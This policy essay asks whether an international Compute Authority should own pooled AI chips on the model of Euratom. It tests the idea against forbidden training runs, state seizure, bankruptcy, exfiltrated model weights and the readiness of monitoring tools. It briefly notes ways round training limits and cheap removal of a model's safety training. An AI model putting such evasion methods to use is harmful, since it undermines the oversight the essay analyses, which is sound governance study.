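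Other proposals are looser. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches a public-private partnership to widen access to advanced AI. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's bank of reactor fuel and the authority the United States proposed in 1946 as precedents for organisations that hold dangerous technology. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* assumes that no European government or company can afford to compete alone. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a similar case for a partnership of mid-sized economies. It estimates that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

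*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would leave chip owners their title but sometimes take away possession, which is almost the reverse of Euratom. The treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. No government would have to own the chips, and large data centres could stay where they are in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them over the internet.

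Two other proposals rely on licences and limits. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that an international agency certify each country's AI rules and that only countries whose rules pass be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Belfield also proposes a joint project between the United States and its allies for the largest training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" made up of licences, a registry, production quotas and limits built into chips.

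So far, governments have pursued less ambitious arrangements than international ownership of compute. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI While the Decision* (Görgen, 2026) reports that China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. It also describes a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman for an American-led forum that would give countries access to AI if they met its standards. The article does not describe either body as an owner of compute.

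None of these proposals relies on Euratom's ownership articles, and no other AI proposal seems to, even though AI governance researchers often look to nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from precedents such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the 1946 plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. People may overlook Euratom because its ownership has had so little visible effect.

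### Is a chip like uranium?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the supply chains for AI chips and uranium. Developers use chips to train models that may be harmless or dangerous, much as enrichment plants turn uranium into fuel or bomb material. Training and enrichment are both slow and expensive, which gives inspectors a chance to detect them. Chips may be easier to control at the source, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

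Sastry and colleagues note limits to the comparison between uranium and chips. Uranium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it and inspectors can check what it is, but chips give off no such signal. Theft of secrets also differs, because a stolen bomb design still requires nuclear material, while anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can skip the expensive training.

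Critics whom Hatz discusses add that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop much of it, and that people disagree far more about its dangers than about those of a nuclear bomb. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that AI plans that lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

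In 2026 the discussion turned more to engineering. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that models that anyone can download make access restrictions less effective, and calls for an international body that resembles the nuclear agency in function without copying it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, borrows a standard of proof from nuclear inspections. Inspectors would have to be able to detect tampering with equipment on chips, but the equipment would not have to be tamper-proof.

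Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip does the processing, so it is more like a centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself. Under Article 86, Euratom owns the enriched uranium that centrifuges produce, but Article 91 leaves ownership of the centrifuges to national law. An equivalent arrangement for compute would therefore give the international body title to trained models and leave the chips to their owners. However, governments that pool compute buy chips, so it makes sense to start with those.

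### A compute version of Articles 86, 87 and 91

Suppose several states set up a Compute Authority and give it the following rights:

1. The Authority owns all the AI chips that its members place in the common pool. (Article 86)
2. An operator that has properly acquired pooled chips has an unlimited right to use them, subject to its obligations under this agreement. (Article 87)
3. National law determines who owns everything else, including the buildings, the data and the trained models. (Article 91)

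This draft is narrower than Article 86 in one way, because the Authority would own only what its members pool, while Euratom owns new civil fuel automatically. It is also broader in that the Authority's title doesn't depend on inspections or end when a chip crosses a border. The draft omits the word "consumption" because using a chip doesn't consume it.

### An operator starts a forbidden training run

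Suppose an operator with 100,000 pooled H100s starts a forbidden training run. The three sentences do not forbid any training, so another rule in the agreement must forbid it. Without such a rule, the operator's right of use is unlimited and the Authority has no grounds to object.

If there is such a rule, the operator has breached an obligation that limits its right of use. The Authority could then ask a court to stop the run and perhaps to order the return of the chips, but the run might finish before the court could act. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and by their figures 100,000 H100s could do that many in 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

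The Authority would also have to notice the run. Ansari describes software that recognises AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, with 95 percent accuracy in tests. When training is rare, most of the software's alerts can still be false. If 10 out of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the software is wrong about 5 percent of each kind of job, it will flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs. Only about one alert in six would be real, and a person would have to investigate each one. Nobody has tested such software systematically against operators who disguise their work.

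To end the run in time, the Authority needs its own staff in the building or a switch it can operate remotely. It can't rely on the company running the machines to cut off access, as cloud companies routinely do with customers' accounts, because here that company is the one breaking the rule.

### The host state takes over the site

If the host's government sends police into the data centre to take the chips, the Authority still owns them and can demand their return or compensation. But the host's own courts may side with their government, and foreign courts often refuse to hear claims against states. The members would therefore have to agree in advance on a tribunal with jurisdiction over all of them, and enforcing its ruling would still depend on the state that took the chips complying.

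Forethought's plan includes two technical protections against this. The leaders of all the founding countries would have "kill switches" for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give a part to each founder, so that nobody could use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) agreed.

The plan's voting rules show why the smaller members would want those switches. The United States is the country most able to take over the sites, and it would hold half the data centres and 52 percent of the votes. If it took them over and the other members wanted the project to sue, it could block the lawsuit whether the decision counted as ordinary, which needs a simple majority, or major, which needs two-thirds. An international owner acts through its members, so its title is not much use against a member that controls the vote. A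 switch held by each government would still work, unless the host's engineers had found a way around it.

Spreading the sites across countries also helps, and it needs no new technology. If one country seized half of the pool, the other half would keep running elsewhere.

### The operator goes bankrupt or sells the chips

Title is most useful when an operator goes bankrupt. Suppose the operator has €100 million of pooled chips in its data centre. If the operator owned them, the liquidator could sell them to the highest bidder to pay its debts. Because the Authority owns them, it can ask for them back and give them to another operator.

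However, the draft sets no end date for the operator's right of use, so the banks may try to seize and sell that right, as they might with a right to use nuclear fuel. The agreement should say that the right ends if the operator becomes insolvent, although some countries' bankruptcy laws restrict such clauses.

Delay costs more with chips than with uranium. A Brazilian company that waits two decades for uranium powder can still hope to resell it, but an H100 would be obsolete by then. If the value of chips falls evenly to zero over five years, as in the EuroHPC clause on transferring machines, €100 million of new chips would lose €40 million in value during a two-year dispute. Data & Society's *The Big AI State* (2026) quotes the finance analyst Advait Arun warning of "rapidly depreciating collateral" in the AI industry.

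If the operator secretly sells the chips, the Authority can sue whoever has them, which it could not do if it only had a contract with the operator. But in many countries, an honest buyer can sometimes become the owner of goods the seller had no right to sell. The Authority also has to find the chips. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination.

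A registry of serial numbers and checks on location would both help. To check location, a trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. According to Ansari, running a system of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. These checks work on any suitable chip, regardless of who owns it.

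### A danger appears that no rule foresaw

Suppose the agreement limits the size of training runs. An operator takes an existing model and gives it far more computing time to think about each problem, and the model becomes able to design dangerous pathogens. No training has taken place, so no rule applies. (Ansari lists this among the known ways round training limits, so people drafting an agreement today would probably think of it. Their successors will have to deal with one that nobody has listed.)

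The Authority could argue, as the Court of Justice did in 1978, that an owner should meet new needs in the public interest. This argument might help it against a member state that wants to handle the danger alone. The second sentence of the draft is a serious obstacle to using the argument against the operator, because it lets the operator use the compute in any way that no obligation rules out.

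The Authority needs a quick way to create new obligations, such as a power to suspend a type of use for 30 days while the members vote. Scher and colleagues propose something similar, in which a technical body could change definitions and methods, subject to a veto by a council whose first members would be the United States and China. This arrangement provides considerable residual authority without requiring ownership of any chips.

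### Somebody copies a trained model elsewhere

Someone can copy a model out of the pool, on a disk or over the internet, without moving any chips. The Authority's title to the chips gives it no claim to the copy. Under the third sentence of the draft, national law determines who owns the model, and the owner may be the operator that sent it abroad.

Whoever holds the copy can do harm without much hardware, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Gomes notes that people can now run smaller models on ordinary computers, and that researchers have removed a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

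Euratom owns the plutonium that forms in reactors, and the Authority could try to follow that example. A fourth sentence could make the Authority the owner of every model that an operator trains on pooled chips. Ownership would give it a better case against a company that took a model without permission, and perhaps a right to have copies deleted.

But a model, unlike plutonium, can be copied, so a thief who returns one may still have it. The law also usually protects information through copyright, trade secrets and contracts, which don't give the owner as simple a claim as property in a physical object. And companies would resist giving up title to their most valuable asset, even if they kept an unlimited right to use it.

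Preventing the first copy matters much more. That requires strong computer security at the site, encrypted weights and limits on who can move large files out of the building. Once a copy is out, the remaining options are to control the chips that run it or to prepare for its misuse.

### How ready are the technical means in 2026?

The five situations require several ways to monitor what chips do and to stop them. Ansari rated 20 such mechanisms in April 2026, and the table covers the most relevant ones.

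| Means | What it would do for the Authority | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Check that the chips are there and look for tampering | Usable now, but takes many people and isn't continuous |
| Suspending customers' accounts | Stop a remote user, if the operator cooperates | Usable now |
| Monitoring electricity use | Find large data centres and show heavy activity | Usable now, but can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing |
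| Location checks by software | Show that a chip hasn't left its region | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| Metering on the chip | Count the operations that each chip performs | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in the chip | Stop chips whose licence has expired | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval of training runs by code | Stop a run from starting unless all the required parties sign | Speculative; no prototype exists |

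The means of control that are ready now mostly depend on a cooperative operator or on people who can enter the building, and those that would work against an uncooperative host are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms need 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to become widespread enough. If chip companies had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would reach that point between late 2031 and early 2034.

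For now, custody gives the Authority most of the control that an off switch would provide later. If the Authority's own staff run the data centre, they can turn the machines off.

### Why an inventory of chips would miss the problem

Euratom's inspectors can learn a lot from weighing uranium, because anyone who diverts it to a bomb has to remove it from an existing stock. Counting chips wouldn't reveal misuse in the same way, because chips don't disappear when somebody misuses them. A data centre with 10,000 chips on 1 June will still have 10,000 on 1 July, whether they were used that month to predict the weather or to train a forbidden model.

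Inspectors would instead have to track how much the chips are used. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator's records account for 6.9 million. Broken machines or idle time might explain the missing 300,000, which are only about 4 percent of the total. But if the chips are H100s working at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 300,000 chip-hours are enough for slightly more than 10^24 operations, the size of training run they would ban.

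Owning chips has one advantage over owning fuel, which is that chips can be reused. Once a utility has burned its fuel, there is little left to withhold. A chip is available again after each job, so an owner that lends chips for short periods can refuse to renew the loan. The unlimited right in the second sentence of the draft would remove this advantage.

Remote access makes users of pooled compute harder to identify than users of nuclear fuel. A utility must have fuel in its reactor to use it, but somebody on another continent can train a model on pooled chips through an operator's account. The draft does not mention such customers. The Authority would need operators to check customers' identities, and even then a customer could split its work between several companies.

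Other governments may also have power over the operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and concludes that a country can't be sure of controlling data centres on its own soil if a foreign company runs them, since that company may have to obey its home government. The Future Society suggests, however, that foreign-owned chips on European soil might already give Europe enough leverage to negotiate access to advanced AI. Control can depend on location and operator as well as ownership, and formal title settles only ownership.

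Chips also age, so the Authority would have to keep buying them to maintain its share. Suppose it starts with 5 percent of the world's compute, buys nothing more, and the world total doubles every year. After three years it has about 0.6 percent. Better methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. At that rate, the requirement falls by a factor of 81 in four years, so a model that once took 10^24 operations takes about 10^22. Dangerous work could then move to chips that the Authority has never owned.

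Because chips age, operators replace them every few years, and each new generation is also a chance to add better meters and stricter terms.

### The case for giving the Authority title

A supporter of title could cite the conference secretariat's 1957 argument that an owner can still act when the rules go out of date. This argument is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear energy because AI methods change much faster than reactors do. As owner, the Authority could claim the right to decide new questions without first proving that its members had given it that power.

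The protection from creditors could also matter a great deal in a financial crisis. If several AI companies failed in the same year, banks would try to sell many chips quickly and would have little reason to ask what the buyers wanted them for. Chips the Authority owned would stay out of those sales.

The most persuasive argument for title, though, is that it could give the Authority legal standing in countries outside the agreement. A licensing rule usually binds only people under the authority of the states that made it, so if stolen chips turn up in a country that never joined, its courts have no duty to enforce the Authority's licences. But courts almost everywhere hear claims from owners who want their property back. The draft sets no territorial limit on the Authority's title, although Euratom's title may end at the border.

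If the Authority buys its own chips, it can keep more of an owner's powers than Euratom did, because nobody else has paid for the chips. Euratom took title to fuel that companies had bought, so it had to promise them nearly complete freedom to use it.

### Can licences and verification do the work without title?

The opposing case is that in most of the five situations, title helped only after somebody added a rule, an inspector or a switch, and those additions would work just as well on privately owned chips. Euratom already controls natural uranium this way without owning it.

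Rules can also give an international body most of an owner's powers. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, holders would have to announce a transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. They could not scrap a broken chip without a certificate of destruction. After a violation, the council could require a country to give up hardware. Governments could take chips from private owners if they paid compensation, as the United States Constitution allows. The treaty would therefore restrict sale, destruction and possession, which are among the most important things an owner normally decides, while leaving formal title with the owner.

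Licences can also cover more than title does, including chips outside the pool, customers on another continent and the models themselves. If the pool held 5 percent of the world's compute, title would have no effect on the other 95 percent.

Information requirements may also be easier to agree on, because companies and governments would probably give up information more readily than property. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tax incentives for universities and small companies that put their chips in large data centres, where the chips could be monitored by fewer inspectors. The universities and companies would still own the chips.

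A licence does not stop an operator that ignores it, and many of the tools for checking whether a determined government is complying don't exist yet. But an operator that ignores its licence is also unlikely to respect a certificate of ownership, so title has the same weakness.

For the ordinary use of chips, the case for licences and verification is therefore much stronger than the case for title. Title is worth having for bankruptcies, stolen chips and claims in foreign courts. It could do more only if the members changed the second sentence of the draft, for example to "An operator may use pooled chips for the purposes stated in its licence until the licence expires, and the Authority decides on every other use."

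With that sentence, an operator that found an unforeseen use would have to ask first. The Authority would have real residual authority, and short licences would give it regular opportunities to use it. But a company that might lose its chips after 90 days would hesitate to build a power station for them or start a year-long project, so the members would have to offer longer licences or share the cost of the buildings. The members would be negotiating the terms of use, much as the six governments did in Paris in 1957, and the Authority's power would depend on the result.
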